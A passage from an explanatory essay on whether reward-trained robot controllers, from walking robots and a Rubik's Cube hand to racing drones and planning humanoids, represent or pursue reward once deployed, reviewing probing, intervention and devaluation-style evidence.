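Luo and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, which had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Another direction, learned from how activations naturally change when the values of the options change, affected the choices more reliably. So a probe can read from a network which action is better even when that information doesn't decide the action, and a successful probe may not identify the right place to intervene. Language models differ greatly from walking controllers, but the same caution applies to SWAQ's velocity estimate.

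Another problem is that SWAQ's designers trained it to make speed and terrain recoverable, so the probes cannot show that reward alone would have led the network to represent them. The team also trained a version with the same recurrent network on reward alone, without reconstruction. It earned less reward and progressed to less difficult terrain than the full version, which suggests that the reconstruction objective helps the network learn to walk. But the published probes cover only the full version, so they don't show what the reward-only network represented.

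Pan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the best policy that uses such a memory falls short of the best policy given the true values by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the reconstruction error. This result covers only the best possible policy, so the one that training found might still use its memory poorly.

Interventions give better evidence of what a controller uses. *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated humanoid whose controller has a memory of 3,609 numbers and a separate branch for depth images. With its memory intact, the robot succeeded in 19 of 21 trials. When the researchers reset the memory to zero before every step, it failed all 21, each within 1.3 seconds. Replacing the depth input at 252 recorded moments did not change the actions, and the depth branch's output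 was zero throughout.

The intervention shows that this controller didn't use depth to choose its steps, although depth is one of its inputs. This holds at least in the tested conditions, where the depth input was a constant and not a real image. The memory test is less specific because it erased everything at once, including the connections by which the memory influences itself. It therefore can't show whether the robot needed an estimate of speed, the timing of its steps or something else. The records of how the controller was trained are also missing.

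### Phases of the gait

Another way to study what a network uses is to measure how its actions change when its inputs change slightly. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues did this in *Mind the Phase* (2026) for policies that control Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. For each policy, they built a table of sensitivities, called the Jacobian, with a row for each of the 12 actions and a column for each input. They then calculated its *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent ways the actions respond. The effective rank is close to 1 if one pattern of response dominates, and 12 if 12 patterns are equally strong.

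One comparison tested ordinary networks against SimBa, a design that adds normalization and shortcut connections. Over the whole gait, the two types responded in almost the same number of independent ways, 9.85 and 9.77. But the SimBa policies responded in about 1.4 more independent ways when most feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while for the ordinary networks the difference was only about 0.1.

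SimBa policies also moved more smoothly, with less joint jitter on the physical robot and about half as much in simulation. Tommaselli and colleagues treat this as an association because the two designs differ in several ways. Training the ordinary networks for twice as many passes over each batch of data produced a similar gap but no better gait reward.

A walking policy can respond to the same sensors differently at different points in a step. Human stumble reflexes do this too, so the finding is consistent with a stimulus-response controller. A sensitivity table shows which inputs affect the network's output, but not whether the network compares outcomes.

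Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, make a stronger claim on weaker evidence. They conclude that their policy "internally acquires" a phase structure. They trained it to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and recorded 5,000 steps of its running. They then compressed each 17-number state into two dimensions, grouped similar states, and chose the number of groups that made each transition most predictable. This gave ten phases, such as landing on the front leg and leaping back into the air. The runner usually went through them in a fixed order, but at one point in the cycle it either started a new cycle or took a detour through four extra phases.

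However, they grouped the states the body passed through and did not examine the network's activations. Simple two-legged machines can walk down a gentle slope with no motors or controller, and a recording of their movements would also fall into repeating phases. The structure may therefore come from the body and the ground as much as from the network. Yasui and colleagues also fit simple, readable models to the policy's actions in each phase, with R² between 0.61 and 0.90. These models describe how the policy's outputs depend on its inputs, but not how the network produces them.

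HalfCheetah is rewarded mainly for running forwards quickly, and forward speed is one of its 17 inputs, so we know without a probe that information about the main part of its reward reaches the network. Unlike SWAQ, it has no commanded speed to match, so it has no set point. It receives something very close to a score at every step, but this alone doesn't make it pursue the score.

### Expected return

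All these studies look for physical quantities or patterns in behaviour. A more direct test would look for the expected return, which the critic estimates during training. No published study appears to have probed a deployed walking policy for it. Research on the insides of robot networks is fairly new, and *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes relatively little earlier work of this kind.

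The closest measurement comes from Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks to play 16 simple video games, keeping the policy, or actor, separate from the critic. They then estimated how much information about future reward each extracted from the screen images. With PPO, the training method that SWAQ also uses, the actor kept about 90% of the information about future reward in its observations, although it was never explicitly trained to predict reward.

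This is weaker evidence that policies represent expected return than it seems, because a policy may keep the information for other reasons. In many games, a picture that shows what to do also shows how well things are going. Garcin and colleagues explain why a good actor doesn't need to know the return, using the example of an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. If each correct decision earns 1 point, a perfect inspector can expect 10 points with ten parts left and 3 points with three left. The critic has to tell these situations apart, but the actor only needs to know whether the part in front of it is defective, because the number of parts left doesn't change the right decision.

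Similarly, a walking policy has to determine where to put its foot, but it can do this without estimating how much reward it will get over the next ten seconds.

In robots, the nearest equivalent is a probe for progress. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied a large model that handles objects according to written instructions. Using only successful attempts, they fitted linear probes to estimate from the model's activations what share of the attempt's time remained. When the estimate fell behind the usual schedule, the robot was often failing. In simulation, the probe's failure score ranked a failed attempt above a successful one about 79% of the time. But the probe estimates time remaining, not reward, and the experiment shows only that an outside monitor can use the estimate, not that the robot uses it.

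The missing experiment on a walker would be fairly easy to begin. Researchers could save the critic, run it alongside the policy in simulation, and fit a probe that predicts the critic's estimate from the policy's last hidden layer. I expect the probe would have some success even if the policy does not use expected return, because a robot that is upright and moving at the commanded speed usually goes on to earn high reward.

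It would be harder, and more informative, to alter that information inside the network and see whether the robot's actions change as they would if the network were comparing outcomes. Researchers have done something similar with plans inside a network that plays a puzzle game.

### Reward-trained programs that people can read

Probes are necessary because nobody can read a policy off a neural network's weights. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using reward to search for short programs. An AI coding agent drafts the outline of a program, an exhaustive search fills in the gaps, and a simulator scores the results. Reward determines which program is kept, much as it determines which weights a neural network ends up with.

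In one game, a character has to find its way around walls to a piece of cheese. The winning program has no memory, no map and no planning. If there is enough clear space ahead, or the cheese is close compared with the clear distance in its direction, the character heads straight for the cheese. Otherwise the program gives every direction a score by multiplying three numbers:

score = clear distance × alignment with the cheese × alignment with a line 45° to the right of the cheese

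The character then moves in the direction with the highest score. On the team's benchmark, which uses the worst result over several random mazes, this program scored 8, compared with 2 for a neural network trained with PPO.

At run time, the program maximizes a score that measures open space and direction, while the reward is for reaching cheese. In some mazes, maximizing the score doesn't lead to the cheese. According to Gumin and colleagues, the character can escape from narrow dead ends but may get stuck in wider ones, or in zigzag mazes where it would have to move away from the cheese for a while. An observer who saw only its successes might conclude that it was planning a route.

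This program proves that optimizing for reward can produce a competent system that contains no representation of reward. It can't show how common such systems are among neural networks, because the programming language was deliberately small and had no commands for planning. But it allows a devaluation test without an experiment. If the designers made the cheese subtract points instead of adding them, the program would stay the same, and the character would still go to the cheese.

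## A robot hand that adapts without further training

The cheese program has no memory, so a dead end that traps the character once will trap it again the same way. A network with a memory can change its behaviour with experience even though its weights stay frozen. The best-known robotic example is a five-fingered hand that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained its controller entirely in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019).

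### The solver and the fingers

An ordinary program, the Kociemba solver, worked out the moves, though OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), credited a pair of neural networks with solving the cube. The hand received the solution as a series of subgoals, such as turning the top face by 90 degrees or flipping the whole cube to put a different face on top. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras. The other, the policy, moved the fingers to carry out each subgoal, and it was the only one of the two that learned from reward.

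In the physical tests, the team had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence had 43 subgoals, consisting of 26 face turns and 17 flips. Over ten trials, the best policy completed 26.8 subgoals on average and finished the sequence twice. It used sensors inside the cube to measure the angle of each face. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 subgoals and never finished the sequence.

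The reward function has three parts:

- the reduction in distance from the subgoal since the previous step
- 5 points for reaching a subgoal
- a penalty of 20 points for dropping the cube

The policy acts 12.5 times a second. It receives the fingertip positions, the cube's position and orientation, the current subgoal, and the remaining offset between the cube and that subgoal, but not the reward.

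The hand sometimes turned the wrong face by accident. The best policies usually turned it back and then continued with the original subgoal. The offset input shows the error directly, so the hand may only be reducing a difference from a set point, as a thermostat does, even though the correction looks purposeful.

### Training in many different worlds

The team used a method they call automatic domain randomization, which varies the simulation rather than trying to match the simulated cube closely to a real one. Training begins in a single simulated world. The algorithm then repeatedly sets one property, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and counts how many subgoals the policy completes. It widens the range if the count is high enough and shrinks it if the count is too low. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (Earth's is 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm,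 and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

The policy's inputs include none of these values. With a memory, it can infer from the last few seconds of movement whether the cube is large or small and adjust its grip, instead of having to use the same compromise for every cube. Adjusting helps the policy reach more subgoals and drop fewer cubes, so training reinforces this behaviour even though the reward function has no term for adapting.

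The memory is a 1,024-unit LSTM, the same type of recurrent layer as in SWAQ. Training determines how each new observation changes the memory, and the memory keeps updating in this way after the weights are frozen. Researchers call the result *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

The variety in training improved performance. Akkaya and colleagues compared two policies with equal training time on a simpler task, turning a plain block. On the physical hand, the policy trained with automatic randomization averaged 13.3 goals in a row, while the one trained on ranges that engineers had picked averaged 2.7.

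### Wiping the memory, changing the physics

To check that the policy was adapting, the team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube up to 50 times. Flips soon settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first one. Some of that gain has nothing to do with learning, because each trial began with the cube in a random and often awkward position. The changes that the team made after the 10th and 30th flips are more informative:

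| Change | Effect on the following flips |
|---|---|
| Memory reset, physics unchanged | Slower at first, then back to normal, with almost no failures |
| New physics, memory kept | Slower at first, with more failures than after a memory reset, then recovery |
| One random joint disabled | A jump in failures, which then gradually declined |

Wiping the whole memory can't show which of its contents mattered, as with the fly-inspired humanoid controller. The second row gives some evidence about this, because the hand kept its memory there and failed more often than with an empty one. Akkaya and colleagues think the policy was still making movements suited to the old physics. A sudden change mid-grip could also cause some failures by itself, but the later recovery, without any weight changes, is hard to explain without adaptation.

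Hands that lost a joint partway through never quite caught up with hands that had lacked one from the start. The team suggests that the memory's earlier contents may have become partly fixed, or that these hands had less time to adapt.

Probes of the LSTM's memory are consistent with this. The team trained small networks to predict from the LSTM's state whether a property of the simulated world was above or below average. At the start of a trial, these networks did little better than guessing. Within seconds, their accuracy passed 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. In a finer test with eight possible sizes, uncertainty about the size fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely sizes to four.

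ANYmal's student and SWAQ each had an added training objective that pushed the network to store facts about its surroundings. The hand's policy had no such objective, so reward in sufficiently varied worlds seems to have been enough. Wider variation also led to memories that held more information. Among policies for the block task, the probe's accuracy in predicting block size rose from 68% to 83% as the randomization grew.

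The hand's memory is fairly close to the knowledge of consequences in Dickinson's definition, because it holds the cube's size, which affects what a push will do. But the network may go straight from "large cube" to a wider grip without predicting what that grip will do. The probes tested only for properties of the world and did not check whether the network predicts outcomes.

### Robot hands in 2026

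Newer hands are more reliable. In *FINGR*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report a hand that succeeded in 99% of 300 face turns and solved all ten scrambled test cubes, in about 137 seconds each. These were smaller 2×2×2 cubes, and the hand could put the cube down on a table to change its grip, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. A separate solver still picks the moves. The hand learned to turn the faces by imitating 435 successful turns by a human operator, not from reward.

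FINGR's network was also trained to predict how contact forces, finger positions and the progress of the turn would change over the next second. Adding this prediction task raised the success rate from 92.7% to 99%. The engineers leave out the prediction output when they run the robot, but the internal features used to make the predictions still feed into its actions. The robot therefore uses information about likely outcomes at run time, although its design does not compare the outcomes of different actions.

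The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) says that reinforcement learning in simulation "remains the workhorse" for turning objects within the hand. One of its examples is HORA, a policy that was trained only on simulated cylinders and then rotated dozens of different real objects. Like OpenAI's hand, HORA infers an object's properties from recent sensor readings.

### When past reward is an input

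All these hands adapt to how objects behave. A network can also adapt to which actions are rewarded, if its inputs include the rewards it has received. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network to choose between two levers that gave rewards with unknown probabilities. The probabilities were different in each episode of 100 choices. At each step the network received its previous action, the reward that followed and the trial number.

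After 20,000 episodes, the team froze the weights and tested the network on new levers. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms for this problem, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the optimal method. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

Suppose such a network chooses between two levers. One gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and before each choice there is a 2.5% chance that they swap. After a long run of wins on the left lever, the probability that left is the better choice next time is about 97%. One loss lowers this to 78%, and a second straight loss lowers it to 29%, so the best policy then switches to the right lever. The frozen policy in the earlier two-action example had no reward input, so it would never have switched.

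### The two-step task

In the lever problem, repeating whatever was just rewarded is a good strategy. Neuroscientists designed the *two-step task* to distinguish this habit from choices based on how the task works. Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) used it in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes a similar network as a model of the front part of the brain.

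Each trial begins with a choice between left and right. Left leads to state A 80% of the time and state B 20% of the time, and right does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial.

Trials with a rare transition are the revealing ones. Suppose the player picks left, lands unusually in B, and gets a reward. A habit strengthened by reward would favour left again. But the reward suggests that B is now the better state, and right is the more reliable way to reach B. If B is better, right yields an average reward of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and left yields only 0.26.

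| After choosing left | Habit favours | Knowledge of the task favours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Left | Left |
| Rare state, reward | Left | Right |
| Usual state, no reward | Right | Right |
| Rare state, no reward | Right | Left |

The team trained the network with a model-free method for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, then froze its weights. Its choices followed the right-hand column, as rats' choices usually do. The network also served as its own critic, producing a running estimate of future reward. On each step, the team compared the error in this estimate with the errors two other algorithms would have made. The errors of an algorithm that planned with a model of the task explained 89% of the variation in the network's errors. The part of a model-free algorithm's errors that did not overlap with the planner's explained almost none of it.

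So a model-free training method produced a network that behaves as if it used a model of the task, but it is less clear whether it does use one. The 80% and 20% transition probabilities never changed, so the network could have learned a fixed rule of tracking which state has given more reward lately, then choosing left for A and right for B. This rule gives the same choices without working out where either action leads. A better test would be to swap the transitions after training, so that left usually led to B, and see whether the network adjusted. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, also considered it unclear which learning algorithm emerges in such networks.

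Some evidence suggests that brains divide learning in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later work on a task in which the rewarded option kept changing. Learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses, while learning within a session depended on network activity.

### Can model-free training produce a reward seeker?

These networks support an objection to the argument that, because reward only changes a policy's weights, trained policies do not seek reward. A model-free algorithm does no planning, but this does not limit what the network it trains can do. Evolution does no planning either, and it produced people who plan. If a network receives its past rewards as input and the best action keeps changing, the highest-scoring policies find out which action is currently rewarded and choose it. Training can therefore produce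 a procedure inside the network that seeks reward.

An experiment in the 2018 paper directly supports this objection. The network chose between a safe lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky one that sometimes gave 4. The part of the network that made the choices received the prediction error, the difference between the actual and the expected reward, instead of the reward itself. With the weights frozen, Wang and colleagues lowered this signal whenever the risky lever gave a reward, and the network chose that lever less often. When they raised the signal after the risky lever gave nothing, the network chose that lever more often. The levers' actual rewards had not changed, so the signal directed the choices.

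This refutes any claim that model-free training never produces a network that can track reward and act on it while frozen. The network may still act without evaluating possible rewards first, since the result doesn't rule this out. In the lever problem above, the rule "switch after two losses in a row" leads to much the same choices as the full calculation, and a network that follows this rule responds to reward as just another stimulus. A quick response to changed payoffs is also not a fair devaluation test here, because training consisted of such changes.

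OpenAI's robot hand supports only part of the objection. Its memory carries out a form of learning that the training algorithm did not contain, but that learning is about physics. Reaching a subgoal added 5 points in every simulated world, and dropping the cube always subtracted 20. Because the definition of success never varied, a procedure for discovering it would not have improved the policy's score.

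The hand has most of the information it would need. The policy could detect progress by storing the previous offset from the subgoal and comparing it with the current one. A drop shows up in the cube's position, and a new subgoal appears when the hand reaches the current one. But if the engineers started rewarding drops after training, none of these inputs would change, and the hand would keep holding the cube.

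When a face of the cube will not turn, the hand often shifts its grip and tries again. This behavior is harder to classify because the published experiments do not show whether the hand is responding to the lack of progress, much as the lever network responds to a missing reward, or only to a cube that has stopped moving.

### What a network needs in order to track reward

A network can track reward only if something in its input depends on reward. Wang and colleagues point out that this can be the reward itself or any signal reliably correlated with it, such as the taste of juice for a monkey. The network also needs information about its recent actions and a memory that lasts long enough to connect them with what followed.

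These conditions make tracking possible, but training must also make it useful. In the lever and two-step tasks, the best choice depended on recent rewards, so a network that ignored them scored badly. Most walking robots train under a reward function that is fixed except for the commanded speed, which they receive directly as an input.

Engineers can supply a reward signal without intending to. For example, if a reward function penalizes energy use, a battery gauge among the robot's inputs carries information about the reward.

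## Racing drones: computing the objective in flight or training it in

The walking robots and robot hands described so far do not calculate their reward while they run. Many other robots choose every command using a formula that scores outcomes. Researchers have compared the two designs in drone racing, where a drone must fly through a series of gates in a fixed order as fast as possible. The drone flies close to the limit of its motors, so a weakness in the controller soon leads to a slow lap or a crash.

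In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) compared a neural-network policy, trained beforehand on reward, with two controllers that optimize an objective in flight. The policy was more reliable, and further experiments showed that better optimization was not the reason.

### Model predictive control

A controller that uses *model predictive control* contains a mathematical model of the machine and a cost function, which gives better outcomes a lower number. It repeats the same steps, often 50 or 100 times a second:

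1. **Predict.** Starting from the drone's current position, velocity and orientation, the model works out where a sequence of commands would take it over the next second or so.
2. **Score.** The cost function adds up the cost of that predicted flight.
3. **Choose.** An optimization algorithm searches for the sequence with the lowest total.
4. **Execute.** The drone carries out only the first command in the sequence.
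5. **Repeat.** The controller measures where the drone has ended up and starts again.

In symbols, the controller looks for the commands u₀, u₁, … that minimize

J = c(x₀, u₀) + c(x₁, u₁) + … + c(x_N)

where x₀ is the measured state, the model predicts each later state from the one before, and c is the cost of a single step. Discarding all but the first command may seem wasteful, but no model is exact. A gust or a weak battery would soon carry the drone away from its predicted path, and planning again from the measured state corrects the error.

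Like a conventional chess program, this controller clearly has a goal at run time. But it needs an accurate model, which is hard to obtain for a drone in fast manoeuvres, and the amount of calculation limits how far ahead it can look. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) gives these drawbacks as reasons for the move towards trained policies.

### Three controllers on one track

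Song and colleagues tested two forms of model predictive control. *Trajectory tracking* follows a timed flight plan. Before the flight, a program spends hours calculating the fastest possible route for the drone model. In flight, the controller minimizes the squared difference between the drone's predicted state and the planned state for that moment. *Contouring control* follows a path without a timetable. Its objective rewards distance covered along the path and penalizes straying from it, so the controller can set the drone's speed during flight.

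The trained policy has two hidden layers of 256 units and no memory. It receives 36 numbers, which give the drone's velocity and orientation and the positions of the corners of the next two gates. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation. The main part of its reward is

r = previous distance to the next gate − current distance − 0.01 × rate of rotation

There is also a penalty of 10 for a collision, which cancels out ten metres of progress, and a bonus of 10 for finishing.

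The policy doesn't receive this reward, but it could estimate most of it. Progress in one step is roughly the drone's speed towards the gate multiplied by the step's duration, and the policy's inputs include the drone's velocity and the gate's position. Song and colleagues did not probe the network to see whether it makes this estimate.

The team designed all three controllers with the same simple "nominal" model of the drone. They tested them in simulation from 50 random starting positions, first with that model and then with a more realistic one that includes detailed aerodynamics. Finally they flew the physical drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate:

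| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

With the nominal model, the controllers that optimize in flight were faster but crashed more often. Even these tests included a 40-millisecond delay and random changes in thrust and drag, so the onboard model never matched the simulated drone exactly. The fastest plan uses all the available power all the time, leaving none to correct mistakes.

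On the physical drone, trajectory tracking had a 0% success rate, crashing immediately after take-off. It was following a plan that required the motors' full thrust, and a more cautious plan would have avoided the crashes. Engineers had previously achieved a 100% success rate with this method by planning for less thrust than the motors could deliver, but their laps took 6.12 seconds.

Song and colleagues also trained a policy for a more powerful drone in ten minutes on a standard workstation. The policy beat three champion human pilots, though it had the advantage of a motion-capture system that measured the drone's position almost perfectly.

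### Same cost, worse tracking

The policy differed from its rivals in both how it was optimized and what it was optimized for. To separate the two, the team trained another policy to follow the time-optimal flight plan, using the same cost function as the predictive controller. This policy tracked the plan worse than the predictive controller with both the nominal and the realistic model, so reinforcement learning had not found a better solution to the same problem. In the nominal simulation, the policy still passed through all the gates, with the same lap time of about 4.9 seconds.

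The team then kept the training method the same and changed the objective, training one policy on the tracking cost and another on progress through the gates. Both flew well with the nominal model. With the realistic model, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate. Neither had trained with randomized physics, so randomization can't explain the difference.

If a gust delays the drone and pushes it half a metre off course, the tracking cost favours catching up with the position planned for that moment, even if that is physically impossible or means clipping a gate. The gate-progress reward favours the fastest safe route from wherever the drone is, because it doesn't depend on a plan.

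So the original policy's advantage came from training on the task itself. The tracking controller had a goal at run time, but it was to stay close to a moving point, a poor substitute for winning the race. The controller tracked that point more accurately than the policy trained on the same tracking objective, but it still crashed.

### Better optimizers

Song and colleagues did not test a predictive controller that minimizes the gate-progress objective in flight. The usual optimization algorithms need a smooth objective, and this one jumps whenever the target switches to the next gate. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) avoided this problem by sampling. In simulation, their controller makes 8,192 random variations of its previous plan, predicts where each would take the drone over the next 0.6 seconds, and takes a weighted average of the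 variations. Each one's weight is proportional to exp(−J/λ), where J is the quantity being minimized and λ is a small constant, so the plans with the lowest J dominate the average.

The cost of each step is the change in squared distance to the gate. Over a whole plan these changes add up to

J = (final distance)² − (starting distance)²

so the controller favours plans that end closer to the gate. The target has to switch partway through a predicted flight once the drone passes the gate, because otherwise the cheapest plan would be to stay there. Zhao and colleagues also added a penalty to keep the drone near the centre of each gate.

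Their physical drone finished a small circular track in 6.56 seconds, compared with 6.33 for a precomputed time-optimal flight. A conventional contouring controller was faster, at 5.84 seconds, but passed through the gates less accurately. The experiment shows that a drone can fly well when it computes in flight nearly the same objective that Song and colleagues used only in training.

Contouring control also improved when *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero and colleagues, 2024) added a virtual tunnel through the gates, an aerodynamic correction based on real flights, and automatic tuning of the weights in its objective. On the track that Song and colleagues had used, the physical drone averaged 5.38 seconds a lap and never crashed. The trained policy had averaged 5.35 seconds with 85% success. The earlier results therefore don't show that optimizing in flight is inherently unreliable.

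The tuning algorithm selected the weights that gave the best lap times, but the cost function measures progress along a path, distance from the path and smoothness, not lap time. So even a controller with an explicit goal can be trained on an objective that differs from the goal it uses at run time.

Comparisons between trained and conventional controllers can also be unfair in less obvious ways. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined earlier studies of drones that follow a set trajectory. Researchers had often optimized the trained controller for the exact task, but roughly tuned the conventional one by hand or gave it less information about the route ahead. When Kunapuli and colleagues treated both alike, the performance gap shrank considerably. The trained controller recovered faster from disturbances, while the conventional one settled closer to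 the target. Their conventional controller was a fixed formula that does no planning, so the result is more relevant to the fairness of such comparisons than to the value of planning.

### Similar flight, different machinery

*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) makes an especially close comparison between two controllers trained with the same reward and algorithm. In one, a neural network outputs the commands directly. In the other, a network outputs the weights of a cost function, and a small predictive controller minimizes that cost over two steps before the drone acts.

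On the physical drone, the direct network averaged 5.39 seconds a lap with 85.7% success, and the version with the built-in optimizer averaged 5.40 seconds with 87.5% success. The lap times were too close to show which one was optimizing in flight. But the optimizer increased training time from 21 minutes to 11.5 hours, and the time needed to calculate each command from 0.5 to 13.5 milliseconds.

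The version with the optimizer did better than the direct network in conditions that neither had met in training. On a simulated vertical course, with a gust pushing on the drone with a force of 1.5 times its weight, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 6.5% for the direct network and 0% for a standard tracking controller. The tracking controller also optimizes in flight, so optimizing in flight is not enough to make a drone robust.

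In the hybrid, the network produces the cost function from the current observation. The drone therefore pursues a goal at each moment, but that goal is itself a trained response to sensor readings.

For simple machines, engineers can get exactly the same behaviour with or without optimization at run time. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called explicit model predictive control, in which engineers solve the optimization problem beforehand for every possible state and store the answers as a set of formulas. This is practical only for small problems.

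Suppose a machine is x metres from where it should be and can move u metres in one step. Its cost is the squared distance that remains plus the squared effort:

J = (x + u)² + u²

The optimal move is u = −x/2, or halfway back. One machine could compute this at every step, while another follows it as a stored rule. From one metre away, both move half a metre. No test could tell them apart by their movements unless it changed the objective.

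### Changing the cost

Suppose the penalty on effort triples, so the objective to minimize becomes (x + u)² + 3u². The move that minimizes it is u = −x/4. Given the new objective, the machine that optimizes at run time moves a quarter of a metre, while the one with the stored rule still moves half a metre. This is the devaluation test from the rat experiments, and the two machines give different results even though they behaved identically before.

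If engineers raise the penalty on rotation in the cost function of a drone's model predictive controller, the controller's next command can change within a few hundredths of a second, but the same change to a trained policy's reward function has no effect on its flying until they retrain it. In their comparison of the two methods, Reiter and colleagues list adaptability as "inherent" for model predictive control and say that reinforcement learning "needs retraining".

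Drone researchers have already made changes of this kind for practical reasons. Krinner and colleagues adjusted the width of the virtual tunnel between test runs, trading safety against speed, without retuning the controller. Zhao and colleagues could switch their controller between tracking, contouring and gate progress by changing one line of code.

These controllers respond only because a person edits the cost function directly. Without that edit, they would keep optimizing the old one, like the earlier planner with the old payoffs.

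The result also depends on which outcome loses its value. If someone moved a gate during a race, the tracking controller would fly to the gate's old position, because its plan was fixed before take-off. The policy receives the positions of the gate's corners and might turn towards the new position, although Zhao and colleagues note that such policies tend to overfit to the track they trained on. The tracking controller is therefore goal-directed about staying near its planned trajectory but as inflexible as a habit about passing through gates.

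The simplest explanation for the racing policy's behavior is that training stored good responses in its weights, much as the toy machine stores its rule. The policy has no memory in which to keep a plan, and it produces each command in a single pass through two hidden layers. To plan, it would have to generate and compare possible flights within that pass, and nothing in the published experiments suggests that it does. It could still have developed a planner, as a puzzle-playing network has, and some newer robot controllers accept a new reward as an input. But if the racing policy only stores responses, world-class racing on a known track does not require a goal held at run time.

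### VIP-Loco, a walker that keeps its estimate of reward

Some robots combine the two designs. In *VIP-Loco*, Shirwatkar, Gupta and Kolathaya (2026) trained simulated legged robots by reinforcement learning and then added a planner for deployment. They tested the method on the four-legged Go1, the two-legged Cassie and TronA1-W, which has two wheeled legs.

During training, one network learns from reward how to walk. A second network, the internal model, learns from the same experience to predict how the body will move, what reward each step will bring and how much reward will follow later. This last prediction serves as a critic, but here the robot keeps it after training.

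At run time, the walking policy proposes some sequences of actions, and the planner adds random variations. The internal model predicts the result of each sequence and scores it:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V

This is the return from the first section, cut off after H steps, with the estimate V in place of all later reward. The planner keeps the highest-scoring sequences that respect limits on the joints and body speed, generates new variations around them, and eventually carries out the first action. It can do this 40 to 50 times a second on a desktop graphics card.

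Shirwatkar and colleagues compared the average return per episode with and without the planner. These are the results for two of the robots:

| Terrain | Go1, policy only | Go1, with planner | TronA1-W, policy only | TronA1-W, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 28.4 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Stairs | 26.7 | 27.9 | 31.3 | 34.1 |
| Climbing | 22.8 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 32.9 |
| Gaps | 24.8 | 26.3 | 31.2 | 30.2 |
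| Crawling | 20.8 | 22.6 | 27.6 | 29.3 |
| Tilting through narrow passages | 16.2 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 24.0 |

Averaged over the six terrains, planning raised Go1's return by about 5% and TronA1-W's by about 8%. With planning, Cassie did slightly worse on gaps and when crawling. Many of the differences are no larger than the reported variation, which is often two or three points. On several terrains, VIP-Loco succeeded about as often as WMP, an earlier vision-based method that does not plan at run time. Shirwatkar and colleagues see VIP-Loco's main advantages as letting engineers inspect its predictions and enforce limits.

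Even without the planner, VIP-Loco is more than a simple reflex, because its policy receives a short predicted future from the internal model along with the sensor readings. Only the planner compares the outcomes of different actions, and it favors those with the highest predicted reward. VIP-Loco is therefore a counterexample to the claim that reward-trained robots never evaluate reward after training.

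But VIP-Loco maximizes a *learned estimate* of reward and receives no actual reward while it plans. If its engineers changed the reward function after training, the internal model would still predict the old reward, and the robot would still pursue it. They could add a new term to the planner's score, such as a penalty for noisy footsteps, if the internal model could predict the noise. The robot could then partly adjust without retraining, but V would still estimate later rewards by the old formula, and the policy would still propose its old movements.

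## A humanoid controller that can be given a new reward

VIP-Loco is largely tied to the reward function it was trained on. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction in a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. An operator can write a new reward function after training, and the robot will act on it without any change to the policy's weights. The operator can instead give the same policy a pose to hold or a recorded motion to follow.

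Roboticists call such a network a *behavioral foundation model* because one long training run prepares it for many tasks. Most of the models that run on physical humanoids learned to reach targets, such as the next pose in a motion. BFM-Zero instead learned through forward-backward representation learning. It is the only model of that type that *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists as running on a physical humanoid.

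### Two maps and a command

At run time, the policy receives recent readings from the robot's joints and body sensors, its recent actions, and a *command vector* z, a list of 256 numbers. It outputs a target angle for each joint 50 times a second. Depending on z, the robot walks, sits or raises its arms. The policy has no input for a reward function, so something else has to translate the reward into z.

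The translation depends on two further networks, which learn alongside the policy in simulation:

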